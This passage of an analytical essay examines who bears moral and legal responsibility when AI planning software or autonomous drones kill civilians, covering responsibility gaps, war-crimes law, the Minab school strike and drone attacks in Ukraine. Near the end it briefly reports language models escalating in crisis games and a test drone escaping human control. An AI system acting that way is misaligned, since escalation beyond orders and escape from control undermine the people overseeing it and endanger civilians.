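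2. The behaviour of a learning system depends on its training and experience as well as its code, so the people who build and use it cannot always predict or control what it does.
3. For some of the harm it causes, therefore, no builder or user meets both conditions.
4. The machine is not responsible either, because it cannot deserve blame or punishment.
5. Nobody is responsible for that harm.
6. It is wrong to fight a war by means that leave nobody who can justly answer for the deaths.
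7. It is therefore wrong to use such machines in war.

Matthias argued that the gap exists, but he did not think giving up learning machines was realistic. Sparrow drew the conclusion about war. He also argued that machines cannot bear responsibility, because punishment makes sense only for something that can suffer. *AI and the future of IR* reaches a similar view for a different reason. It accepts both people and formal organisations as moral agents, but finds that machines currently lack "reflexive autonomy", roughly the capacity to reflect on one's own reasons for acting.

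Sparrow was writing about weapons that mostly did not exist yet. In 2026, Jacobin introduced an interview with him, *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here*, by saying that AI was already killing people.

The argument needs some changes to apply to planning software. An autonomous weapon may strike a target that no person chose, but a commander who receives a plan can refuse it, change it or ask for more time. She therefore usually meets the control condition, at least formally, so any responsibility gap would have to come mainly from limits on what she could have known.

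That condition is hardest to meet when a plan is creative. Staffs learn how familiar plans go wrong from other staffs' mistakes. An officer who plans artillery fire near a school knows to ask whether the children have left. An unfamiliar plan has no such history, so the officers reviewing it have to work out for themselves what to ask. The usual legal standard, what a reasonable commander would have foreseen, also becomes vague when no reasonable commander has tried anything similar.

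But the effects of a surprising plan can still be predictable. Nearly all officers know that hospitals need electricity, even if few would think of using a power cut as bait. Once the commander had the plan in front of her, she could easily have seen the danger to the patients.

The answer would be different if the hospital's generator had worked, but the power cut had stopped the pumps in an old mine that no map showed, and the water had drowned a family sheltering in the tunnels. Even a careful staff would probably have missed that danger, so this case is a much better candidate for a real responsibility gap than the hospital case. Anyone who debates responsibility gaps without separating the two will tend to excuse people who failed to ask an obvious question.

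### What a criminal court would have to prove

Criminal liability depends on a person's state of mind as well as their actions. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), a person normally commits a crime only if they act with intent and knowledge. They must intend the act, and either intend its result or be aware that the result will follow in the ordinary course of events. To convict someone of a disproportionate attack, prosecutors must show that the attacker knew the attack would cause civilian harm clearly excessive in relation to the military advantage.

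The same six deaths could therefore have very different legal consequences for the commander.

| What the commander knew | State of mind | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The patients would die when the power failed | Knowledge | A war crime if she also knew that the harm would be clearly excessive |
| The generator record might well be wrong, but she went ahead without a check | Recklessness | Some international tribunals have accepted this for attacks on civilians, but the ICC generally requires more |
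| She never thought about the hospital, though a careful commander would have | Negligence | Rarely a war crime, though it may be an offence under national military law |
| Her staff telephoned the hospital, which wrongly said that the generator worked | No fault | No offence |

Courts are supposed to judge a commander's decision on the information available at the time. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway because he had honestly, though wrongly, believed that Soviet troops were about to pursue his army. The tribunal convicted him of other crimes. The rule protects commanders from hindsight, but it could also reward those who avoid finding things out, so the duty to take feasible precautions is especially important here.

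Attacks on electricity supplies can lead to charges. In 2024 the ICC issued arrest warrants for senior Russian officers over strikes on Ukraine's power grid. But those allegations concern a long campaign, and a single attack meant to draw soldiers out of a town would be much harder to prosecute.

### From the commander to the state

In the invented case, the commander was probably negligent. She had twelve hours, an engineer and a legal adviser, and somebody could have found out within minutes what else depended on the substation.

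Even if she had known, she might have been free to approve the plan, because six deaths might not have been excessive compared with the fighting it avoided. But then she could have sent a generator to the hospital or arranged to move the patients. Her fault was to miss an easy precaution. She is morally responsible for that and may face discipline, but she has probably not committed a war crime. Zampaglione and colleagues warn that using AI in value judgements could produce cases like this, in which legal and moral responsibility do not coincide.

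Her staff share the legal duty of precaution because they helped plan the attack. Each of them could reasonably defend their own part. The intelligence officer used the official database, the legal adviser checked whether the plan attacked a protected site and correctly concluded that it did not, and the engineer calculated which transformers to hit. Nobody had the job of asking who would lose power. Scholars of organisations call this the problem of many hands, where so many people contribute to a result that no single contribution seems to explain it. The individual officers deserve some blame, and whoever divided up the work probably deserves more.

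The software's developer had never heard of the hospital, but its programmers knew, or could easily have known, that their system scored enemy losses and ignored the harm to civilians when a substation fails. By Sparrow's argument, the company is not responsible if it told the army about this weakness, because the army then knowingly took the risk. If the company hid the weakness to win a contract, it bears a good deal of responsibility for the deaths.

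Responsibility for harm from a machine-made plan is hard to establish in court. Assisting a war crime generally requires at least awareness of the crime, and when a machine made the plan, there may be no crime to assist. Suing the company that built the system is also difficult. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court protected military contractors from claims over design defects if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor had disclosed any dangers it knew about that the government did not.

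That protection puts more responsibility on the authority that bought the system. Suppose its officials tested the software for speed and battles won but not for indirect harm, and left the hospital records without an update for two years. They could have known that there would be errors like the one about this generator, though not that particular error. If 2 per cent of the correct entries become wrong each year, about 4 per cent are wrong after two years, or about 20 in a database of 500 hospitals.

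The procuring authority therefore meets the knowledge condition, while the commander may not. It knew about the type of error and had years to correct it. Yet procurement decisions pass through many committees, and officials who make them badly seldom face anything worse than a critical audit. A legal review before the system's first use might have caught the problem if the reviewers had looked beyond the list of forbidden targets.

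Unlike criminal law, state responsibility does not require a guilty individual. A state commits an internationally wrongful act when conduct attributable to it, including the conduct of its armed forces, breaches one of its international obligations. Whether intent matters depends on the obligation. A state can breach its duty to take feasible precautions without intending to harm anyone, so the state in this case probably broke the law even if no officer committed a crime. It would then owe reparation.

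Collecting compensation from a foreign state is slow. States are generally immune from lawsuits in other countries' courts, so victims' families would usually depend on their own government to bring a claim. The International Court of Justice can hear such a claim only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. In 2022 it ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million for Uganda's conduct in a war that began in 1998.

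State responsibility also has limits. If the staff had telephoned the hospital and received a wrong answer, or if the victims had been the family in the unmapped mine, the state might not have breached any obligation, in which case the families would have no legal claim.

### Command responsibility without a human subordinate

Under the international law doctrine of command responsibility, military commanders can be criminally liable for crimes they did not order. A commander is liable for crimes by forces under her effective control if she knew or should have known that the forces were committing or about to commit them, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the crimes or have them punished. The Rome Statute's "should have known" standard is lower than the intent and knowledge that the ICC usually requires, so the doctrine may look like a way to close the gap in responsibility for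 machine-made plans.

It fits machines badly, because its authors had soldiers in mind:

- **There has to be a crime.** A soldier who murders a prisoner commits one. Software has no criminal intent, so its recommendation cannot be a crime, however terrible the result.
- **The warning signs are different.** A commander may hear that a platoon has been beating prisoners. A planning system can perform well for months and then fail on the first problem of a new kind.
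- **Punishment has no equivalent.** A commander can have a soldier arrested, which may also deter the others. She can switch software off or send it back for retraining, but neither step punishes or deters it.
- **Her control may be shallow.** She can reject a plan, but she usually cannot change the model or its data, which a company may maintain from another country.

The commander who approved the power cut can answer for her own decision, so the doctrine of command responsibility isn't needed in her case. It might matter for the general above her. If he knew that his brigades were approving machine-made plans without asking about civilian services and did nothing, he plainly failed at his job. But if the brigade commander was only negligent and committed no war crime, the general can't be held liable under the doctrine, because it requires a crime by a subordinate.

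An army could still adopt the idea as a professional rule. An officer who learns that the software has marked a hospital in the wrong place would have to suspend its use and report the fault, much as she would have to remove a dangerous sergeant. If she kept using it, she could be held directly responsible for that choice, without treating the software as her subordinate.

### The moral crumple zone

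People who worry about a responsibility gap assume that nobody will be blamed. The American anthropologist Madeleine Elish studied the opposite problem, in which a person takes the blame for the failure of an automated system over which he or she had little control. She coined the term "moral crumple zone" for such a person, after the part of a car that gives way in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the nearest human operator protects the reputation of the technology and of the company behind it. Her paper on the idea circulated at a conference in 2016 and appeared in a journal in 2019.

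One of Elish's examples was Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the aircraft. The pilots made serious mistakes, but Elish argued that public accounts concentrated on those mistakes and paid too little attention to a design that left the pilots in control of a confusing aircraft with almost no warning.

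An army that uses planning software always has a similar person available, namely whoever clicked "approve". Suppose the power-cut plan had gone to a lieutenant who had to clear 40 plans an hour and could not see the age of the generator record. An inquiry could find that he approved it, call the deaths human error and leave the software in service. Blaming him would hide a gap in responsibility without closing it. The commander in the original case had time, advisers and a real power to refuse, so blaming her would be fair. An inquiry therefore has to look at the conditions in which the officer approved the plan.

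Zampaglione and colleagues describe a related effect, a "moral buffer" that autonomous weapons create between people and the harm they cause. The two effects could occur in the same headquarters. Because a machine wrote the plan, officers may feel less responsible when they approve it, and then receive all the blame if it fails.

Good records help establish what happened, but *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) warns against confusing traceability with accountability. A log might show that a lieutenant opened a machine-made plan at 12:10 and approved it a minute and a half later. An inquiry would still have to decide whether he should have noticed the danger, and who set his workload. Without a log, it may be unable to establish even the basic facts. Hehir (2026) reports in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* that when the Pentagon was asked about civilian deaths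 from reported AI-enabled strikes in Iraq in 2024, it said it could not determine whether AI had played a part. Hehir campaigns for binding rules on such weapons, but the answer she reports is troubling whether or not one supports her proposals.

### Blame for approving the unforeseeable

Some critics of the idea of a responsibility gap reply that approving a plan one cannot foresee is itself culpable. A drunk driver may be unable to see the pedestrian he hits, but he is still to blame because he chose to drive. On this view, a commander who uses software she does not understand has made a similar choice, and her ignorance does not excuse her.

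A rule against using any plan whose effects cannot all be foreseen would condemn nearly every commander in history, because all battle plans, even familiar ones, have effects that nobody foresees. Suppose a commander can either fight a street battle or cut off the power. Her staff expects the battle to kill 40 civilians. It foresees no deaths from the power cut, but allows a 10 per cent chance of some unknown disaster that would kill 100. The power cut then has an expected toll of 10 deaths, a quarter of the toll from the battle. Rejecting it because she could not foresee everything would probably be the worse decision.

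A narrower and more convincing version is that people are culpable for leaving a danger unexamined when they could easily have checked for it. This covers the hospital but not the mine, which no reasonable check would have revealed.

Even the narrower version may not fully explain who is responsible for the deaths. If a second commander had approved the same plan just as carelessly against another town, where the hospital's generator worked, both would have taken the same risk, but only the first commander's decision would have led to six deaths. Philosophers call this moral luck and have never agreed on whether the unlucky commander deserves more blame. If she does not, this reply explains only why she is to blame for being careless.

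### Responsibility that people share or accept in advance

The argument for a gap is based on a search for one person who meets both conditions in full, but one person's blame does not shrink when others share it. If two soldiers together push a prisoner off a roof, each is responsible for the death. Likewise, the commander, her staff, the developer and the procuring authority could all bear serious responsibility for the harm to the hospital.

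In practice, people take less care when they expect somebody else to check. If five people each have a 50 per cent chance of asking about the hospital, there is a 3 per cent chance that nobody asks (0.5⁵). If each relies on the other four and has only a 10 per cent chance of asking, the chance that nobody asks rises to 59 per cent (0.9⁵).

The obvious remedy is to make a specific person responsible. Chateigner (2026), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Military Operations*, proposes named accountability roles, audits that use undisclosed tests, stricter conditions for riskier uses, and a NATO evaluation standard. He examined how these measures might have changed eight documented cases between 1988 and 2025, and found that each addressed a known type of failure but none was enough by itself. This method makes any safeguard look more effective than it is, because the person applying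 it already knows what went wrong. Still, a named officer responsible for effects on civilian services would have had an obvious reason to ask about the substation. That officer would also need the power to stop the plan, because otherwise the army would only have chosen in advance who would take the blame.

*Institutionalizing proxy responsibility*, which deals with decisions to go to war, suggests that an actor should take responsibility for decisions made by a machine that cannot bear it, with AI oversight bodies to make the arrangement work. In the brigade's case, a general might sign a statement before the software enters service, agreeing to answer for the results of its plans whether or not anyone could have foreseen them.

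This partly meets Sparrow's objection that it is unfair to hold people responsible for what they could not control. It is less unfair if they agreed beforehand to be held responsible and could have declined, though an officer whose promotion depends on signing has little choice. The general can promise to explain what happened, apologise, compensate the families and resign, but making that promise does not make him guilty. In the same way, a parent who pays for a window their child broke takes responsibility without having broken it. A criminal court would still need proof of what the general himself did and knew.

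### Compensation without fault

The families in the mine might care less about guilt than about whether anyone helps them. A state could owe them compensation even if it did nothing wrong. A 1972 convention provides a precedent by making a state that launches a space object liable for damage the object causes on the ground, regardless of fault. In 1978 a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada, and the Soviet Union later paid three million Canadian dollars.

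States have also paid for deaths in military operations without accepting that they had to. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million, without admitting legal liability, to the families of the 248 Iranians aboard the airliner that the USS Vincennes had shot down eight years earlier. The families received $300,000 for each wage-earning victim and $150,000 for each other victim.

A no-fault rule would make such payments a duty and cover the cases that state responsibility leaves out. It might also encourage care, but only if the payments are large enough. Suppose checking a hospital's generator costs an army $20,000 and has a 2 per cent chance of saving six patients. At $150,000 per death, the expected saving in compensation is 0.02 × 6 × $150,000, or $18,000, so an army that considered only money would skip the check. At $300,000 per death, the expected saving is $36,000, and the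 same army would make the check.

A rich state could treat compensation payments as a running cost. Most people would find that calculation repellent, which is a fair objection to relying on compensation alone. The families also don't learn from the money why the power went off, and a state that pays quickly may hope that they will stop asking.

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, writes in her 2026 essay *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* that years of scholarship have not bridged the responsibility gap in a way that takes moral responsibility seriously. Attention has gone instead to "responsible AI", meaning design standards and legal compliance. She traces "responsibility" to the Latin for pledging something in return. In her view, being responsible means answering to other people and seeing those affected by an action as human beings,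 not data points. In her 2025 essay *On the new demise of ethics*, she argued that ethics has already disappeared from armed forces that can inflict violence on a large scale at machine speed.

Her view explains something about the power cut that the legal analysis misses. The plan treated the hospital as an entry that the software had to avoid hitting, and every check confirmed that it had. Nobody thought about the people inside. A commander who had imagined facing their families might have asked about the generator even if no rule required it.

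Schwarz also wants people to ask whether what they are doing now is likely to lead to a more violent future, instead of how to make instruments of violence comply with the law. That is a good question for a government deciding whether to buy such a system. It is less useful to an inquiry into deaths that have already happened, which still has to decide who failed at what. A general who sincerely accepts responsibility for everything may make that harder to decide.

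### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. Published death tolls range from more than 150 to nearly 200, and most of the dead were children. Several inquiries have examined the strike, but because the American one remains unpublished, much of what people believe about it comes from unnamed sources.

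The most detailed public findings come from the United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran, which reported in September 2026. The mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed war crimes, and concluded that Iran's government had committed crimes against humanity against its own people (Global Issues, *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians*, 2026).

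*UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes the mission's reasoning on Minab. The mission concluded that U.S. forces had relied on inadequately verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. It found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes, and considered the building clearly identifiable as civilian. In its view, the United States had been reckless, not just negligent, because it was "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object".

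"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt, and a fact-finding mission cannot convict anyone. The finding, as reported, also attributes the awareness to the United States rather than to a particular officer. That is enough to support a claim of state responsibility, but a criminal court would have to establish which person was aware of the risk, and even then the ICC might require more than recklessness.

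President Trump said in June that "nobody" had purposefully attacked the school. This does not contradict the mission, since a person can act recklessly without meaning to kill children.

The American investigation is known mainly through leaks. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that military investigators had preliminarily found the United States responsible for the Tomahawk missile strike, and that outdated targeting data may have caused the mistake. Two sources gave Reuters (2026) the same possible explanation. A Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also described a probable intelligence error on the target list. The accounts agree, although the reporters may have spoken to some of the same officials. Human Rights Watch (2026) argued in *Iran* that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, which is a strong argument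 if the leaks are right.

Two later claims about the role of software are still allegations. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three unnamed sources said officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". The warnings reportedly appeared in the Pentagon's target-development software. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* carried a Bloomberg report that Pentagon investigators had found that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI contributed to the strike.

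The Pentagon has published nothing showing which program the investigators meant, what it recommended, or who relied on it. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) confirms Maven's general role in the campaign but does not establish that the software selected the school.

Responsibility depends on which account is true. If software presented the school as a valid target and officers trusted it, the cause may have been automation bias, and some of the responsibility lies with those who built, tested and bought the system. If the software flagged the record as old and officers overrode the warning, they met the knowledge condition, and there is no responsibility gap. Both could also be true of different people. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that the strike was part of a plan no officer would have thought of. Out-of-date records are a well-known source of error, so Minab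 resembles the case of the hospital's generator much more than that of the unmapped mine.

In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed another CNN report that the Pentagon had held up an intelligence review of the strike. By mid-October, according to the Bloomberg report, senior officials intended to withhold the main findings until after the November elections at the earliest, though they had not settled the timing. Officials told Bloomberg that the report had been all but complete for months, but the Pentagon's official position was that the investigation was still going on. A defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of its completion, but that period would not begin while the Pentagon said the investigation was continuing.

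## Arguments for and against delegating battlefield decisions

Some people would object to letting a machine decide who dies even if an army named a responsible officer for every machine-made plan and compensated every victim. Others think it would be wrong to keep people in charge if machines killed fewer civilians. The two sides argued for years about hypothetical weapons, but since June 2026 they have had reports from Ukraine of real ones. The evidence is still incomplete.

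### Attacks without an operator in Ukraine

The Ukrainian claim concerns events in 2024 but first became public in New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). Alexander Kokhanovskyy, founder of the drone company Aero Center, said that ten quadcopters had attacked near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in what he called Terminator mode. Главком's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, a Ukrainian report on the interview, adds that the drones flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then searched an area by themselves. Nobody could see their video or call them back. Piloted drones inspected the area afterwards, and Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes Kokhanovskyy's account of the toll as "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

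The only source for the claim is a man who sells drones. No video of the attack exists, and inspectors who later reach a site near an active front may find bodies but be unable to establish which weapon killed them. Glavcom reports that Ukraine's defence ministry forbids full autonomy in the final stage of an attack, though officials have discussed relaxing the rule with manufacturers.

The Russian case has better evidence. On 6 July 2026 a small fixed-wing drone hit an apartment building beside a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists what Ukrainian investigators told The New York Times about the drones used against the city:

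- They carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator.
- The fatal drone flew in a group of about six, and none of them transmitted radio signals.
- They contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small consumer computer.
- The computer was not encrypted, so experts could read the terrain images that guided the drone and the code that specified which kinds of object to attack.

The missing antennas and radio silence suggest that nobody was steering the drone, but they do not prove that software picked the target, since a cruise missile can also fly to fixed coordinates without a pilot. The evidence that software picked the target is the code, and the description of that code comes from one side in the war. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its own, but the Times article shows the wreckage of two similar drones, not the one that killed the three civilians.

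"Fully autonomous" may also overstate what happened. Operators sent the drone to a petrol station, and its software chose what to hit there, probably the propane tanks. If the petrol station was the target, a person chose it and the software chose only the aim point. The drone expert Vadim Kushnikov, quoted in Digi24's *„În câțiva ani, vom trăi ca în filmul Terminatorul*, called the drone a preprogrammed tool that had learned to follow certain objects. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, the drone failed to get round a building on its approach; the software did not mistake people for tanks. A pilot might have steered clear or broken off the attack, but people decided to attack a petrol station in a city.

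Ukraine ran its own trials of a fully autonomous system in 2026, targeting fuel storage and military equipment in occupied Crimea, according to Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*). Meduza found no reports of deaths from those tests.

### Fast enemies and jammed radios

A missile that appears 21 kilometres from a ship and flies at 700 metres a second arrives in 30 seconds. If the crew takes 20 seconds to identify it and approve a shot, it has ten seconds left to shoot the missile down. The American legal scholars Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman argued in 2013 that this time pressure would push armies towards autonomy, because faster machines on one side leave the other too little time for human decisions. Their argument depends on the assumptions that the slower side loses and that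 the machine decides about as well as a person would.

The first assumption holds for a ship under attack but rarely for an army that chooses when to attack, and sometimes the army itself creates the shortage of time. According to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, Chinese state television showed one soldier controlling more than 200 drones in January, a claim that nobody has independently verified. If the soldier spent ten seconds on a decision for each drone, one round of decisions would take more than 33 minutes. But a commander could avoid that delay by assigning more soldiers.

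Jamming provides a better argument for autonomy, and it explains much of what both armies have built. Many radio-controlled drones in Ukraine fail before they reach a target. In NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), the Ukrainian manufacturer Yaroslav Azhnyuk describes a drone whose onboard computer takes control for the last 500 metres. His company says its guidance module costs from $150 and raises hit rates two to five times. If the module only doubles the hit rate, a $1,000 drone that hits one time in five would go from $5,000 per hit to $2,875, including the price of the module. These are a seller's figures, but Ukraine's defence ministry reported in September that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year.

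Azhnyuk defends his product by saying "it's the human that decides how to use that tool." That is a fair description of a drone whose operator has already picked out a particular vehicle. At 100 kilometres an hour, the drone covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds, so the operator's judgement has little time to go out of date. But the operators of the drones at Bakhmut never saw the people they killed, so his description fits those drones poorly.

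Jamming therefore justifies autonomous guidance more easily than autonomous choice of targets. Armies can also counter jamming in other ways, such as with drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. But if jamming cuts the link before the operator has found a target, guidance over the last 500 metres is useless, and the army has to let the software choose the target or give up the attack. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that such incentives will lead software to replace human targeting completely.

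### Arkin's case for machines without fear

Ronald Arkin, who designed the ethical governor, made the best-known moral case for armed robots in "The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems", an article from 2010. He argued that:

1. Soldiers often break the law of war because they are frightened, angry or eager for revenge.
2. A robot has none of these feelings. It also does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it is sure that someone is hostile.
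3. A robot does not have to be perfect to be an improvement. It only has to obey the law more reliably than soldiers do.
4. If robots reach that standard, using them would save civilians.

To support the first premise, Arkin cited a 2006 US military survey of soldiers and Marines in Iraq. About a tenth said they had mistreated civilians, and fewer than half agreed that all civilians deserved dignity and respect. He also pointed to the USS Vincennes, whose crew he thought had interpreted new information to fit the attack they already expected. Arkin did not claim that existing robots met his standard, and he later supported a moratorium until they did.

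His third premise is about results, so it needs evidence, and a lack of fear is weak evidence by itself. The Zaporizhzhia drone had no anger or fear, and it still flew into an apartment building. People in the city now prop plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the drones' image recognition. A robot that fires only when it has identified a target with high confidence is no safer for civilians if those identifications can still be wrong.

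Autonomous weapons would not panic, but they may also never refuse an order. Hehir warns that regimes and terrorists could use capable autonomous weapons for massacres. The murder of hundreds of Vietnamese villagers by American soldiers at My Lai in 1968 supports both sides. Robots limited by Arkin's governor should have refused to shoot the villagers. But a human pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed his helicopter between the soldiers and some of the survivors and got those survivors out. If a commander had removed the governor, robots would have carried out the massacre, and none of them would have intervened as Thompson did. The benefit Arkin describes therefore depends on who can change the software as well as on how well it works.

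### Surrender, context and a firefight in Afghanistan

Critics also doubt that software can understand what people in a war are doing. Hehir argues that algorithms detect patterns but miss context, so an autonomous weapon may not recognise that a soldier is surrendering. Designers could train it to recognise raised hands or a white flag, but a wounded soldier may be unable to give either signal, and an enemy may fake them. Remote control leaves some chance of mercy because a person is watching the video. In 2022 Ukraine published instructions for Russian soldiers on how to surrender to a drone. Artillery shells can't accept a surrender either, but people choose their targets.

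Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, bases his case for human judgement on his own mistake. In August 2009 he led a platoon of U.S. Army Rangers in a 27-hour firefight in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan. They had climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet and already taken casualties. Intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was tracking the platoon and closing in. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they fired on the wrong place. A bullet wounded one Ranger, and another nearly lost his eyesight to a ricochet. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

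Ramos thinks AI that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have prevented the mistake, but he objects to letting AI make the decision. He argues that close ground combat is chaotic and full of deception, and that software only compares what its sensors detect with patterns it has learned. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and a soldier judges which from behaviour and context. Ramos holds that AI "structurally cannot" replace that judgement in ground combat. He names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, among those who think more data and computing power will overcome this limit.

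The firefight is weak evidence for his conclusion, because a human made the decision and got it wrong. All the reports available to Ramos agreed, so a machine with the same reports might well have fired too, though one that knew where every Ranger was might not have. His account does support using software to check a decision before a person makes it. It also shows a commander taking responsibility in a way no machine could, but that did not prevent the mistake.

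One remembered case also cannot show whether people or machines err more often. A soldier remembers the day he shot his own men much better than the many days when he correctly held fire. A fair comparison would put people and machines in the same situations and count the mistakes each made. If people erred in 2 per cent of decisions and machines in 1 per cent, researchers would need about 2,300 decisions from each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual statistical standard. No such comparison exists for close combat, so neither Ramos nor Arkin has the error rates that would settle their disagreement.

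A story from another former Ranger, Paul Scharre, makes a better case for human judgement. In his book *Army of None* (2018), he recalls hiding with a sniper team near Afghanistan's border with Pakistan in 2004. A girl of about five or six walked around them with some goats and, they realised, reported their position by radio. Scharre believes the law of war would have allowed them to shoot her because she was scouting for the enemy, but nobody on the team suggested it. A robot that perfectly obeyed the law as Scharre understands it might have killed her. This too is a single case, but it shows that people can choose to spare someone the rules allow them to kill, and a lower error rate would not provide that.

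### Human dignity

Better recognition would not answer some critics' objections. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was the UN's expert on unlawful killings, argued in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council that machines should not have the power of life and death over people. On this view, every human life has a value that calls for serious thought before anyone takes it. A machine can't grasp that value or give it that thought, so a person killed on its decision is treated as an object, even if the attack is lawful and accurate.

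Other methods of killing in war also involve little thought about the individual. A gun crew that shells a wood at night knows nothing about the soldiers in it. Defenders of the dignity argument can answer that somebody decided to shell that wood at that hour, but somebody also decided to launch the drones at Bakhmut. The difference is one of degree and depends on how much the person who acts knows about who will be there. By that measure, the dignity objection is weak against a drone that follows a tank chosen by its operator and much stronger against drones that kill whatever they find in an area. One academic who commented on the Bakhmut claim called that kind of killing a theft of human dignity.

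The dignity argument also becomes harder to defend if machines are safer. Suppose an attack would kill 20 civilians under human control and ten under machine control. Anyone who still preferred human control on grounds of dignity would have to accept ten more deaths. Amanda Sharkey, a British computer scientist, concluded in a 2019 article that campaigners should combine dignity with objections about the law of war and human control, rather than rely on it alone.

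Many people object to letting machines decide to kill. At the end of 2020, Ipsos asked nearly 19,000 adults in 28 countries about weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Sixty-two per cent opposed their use in war and 21 per cent supported it. Two-thirds of the opponents said that machines should not be allowed to kill. Campaigners against the weapons paid for the survey. Its question described the weapons fairly but did not mention any possible benefits.

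Michael Horowitz, who later helped run the aircraft-identification experiments, published a study in 2016 in which he gave Americans different descriptions of autonomous weapons. Support rose when the descriptions said that other countries were developing the weapons or that they would protect American troops. The Ipsos figure is therefore a reasonable measure of people's first reaction but a poor guide to what they would accept in a war. Both surveys predate the attacks in Ukraine, and neither included questions about plans written by machines.

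### Fewer dead soldiers, and perhaps more wars

The American philosopher Bradley Strawser argued in 2010 that commanders have a duty to spare their soldiers unnecessary risk. If a machine can do a justified task as well as a soldier, with no more danger to civilians, a commander who sends the soldier needlessly risks a life. Strawser was writing about remotely piloted drones, which already keep the pilot away from the target. Autonomy adds a smaller benefit, mainly for drone crews near the front. An enemy can trace a crew by its radio signals, and a drone with no control link does not give away the crew's position.

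Opponents fear that governments will start wars more readily if fewer of their own people die in them. The American philosopher Peter Asaro explored this danger in "How Just Could a Robot War Be?" (2008). A government that cares about its own casualties fights only when it expects the gains to outweigh them, so it will consider more wars worth fighting if it expects fewer casualties in each. If machines halved the deaths in each war but governments fought three wars where they would once have fought one, total deaths would rise by half.

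The usual reply is that this objection would also apply to body armour, field hospitals and everything else that makes soldiers safer. Few people want soldiers to die so that politicians will think harder about going to war, and a country under attack, like Ukraine, did not choose its war. But a government that does have a choice may still go to war more readily if fewer of its soldiers will die. Requiring parliament to approve a war would address that danger more directly than keeping soldiers in harm's way, provided that parliament still cares about wars in which few of the country's own citizens die.

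### When automated systems react to each other

Scharre warns of a "flash war", in which two automated forces might start a fight that neither government wanted. For example, if a patrol drone turned towards a ship, the ship's defences might shoot it down and the other drones might return fire. The term is an analogy with the flash crash of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes as automated trading programs reacted to one another.

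A simple model shows why the pace matters. Suppose each side answers every attack with one that is g times as strong. After n answers, the attack is gⁿ times as strong as the first. After 20 answers, it has faded to about 1 per cent of its original strength if g is 0.8, or grown 38-fold if g is 1.2. That growth takes 20 hours if each answer takes an hour, which gives leaders time to telephone each other, but only one minute if machines answer every three seconds.

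People escalate too, and the language models in crisis games escalated without any time pressure from automatic weapons. A designer can also set g below 1 by limiting replies to shooting down incoming weapons, but this works only if both sides do it and neither mistakes the other's defence for an attack. No one has documented a war that started through automated escalation. Hehir describes a U.S. Navy test in which a drone escaped human control for three minutes and caused a tugboat to capsize. The accident involved only one automated system, but it shows how little time people may have to step in.

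### Tracking and tracing

Most of these arguments depend on how much control people keep. Campaigners made "meaningful human control" a common demand in 2013 without defining it precisely. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it, based on a theory of free will in which people control their actions when those actions respond to reasons.

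**Tracking** requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. **Tracing** requires that any result lead back to at least one person who designed or used the system and who understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them to account for what it does.

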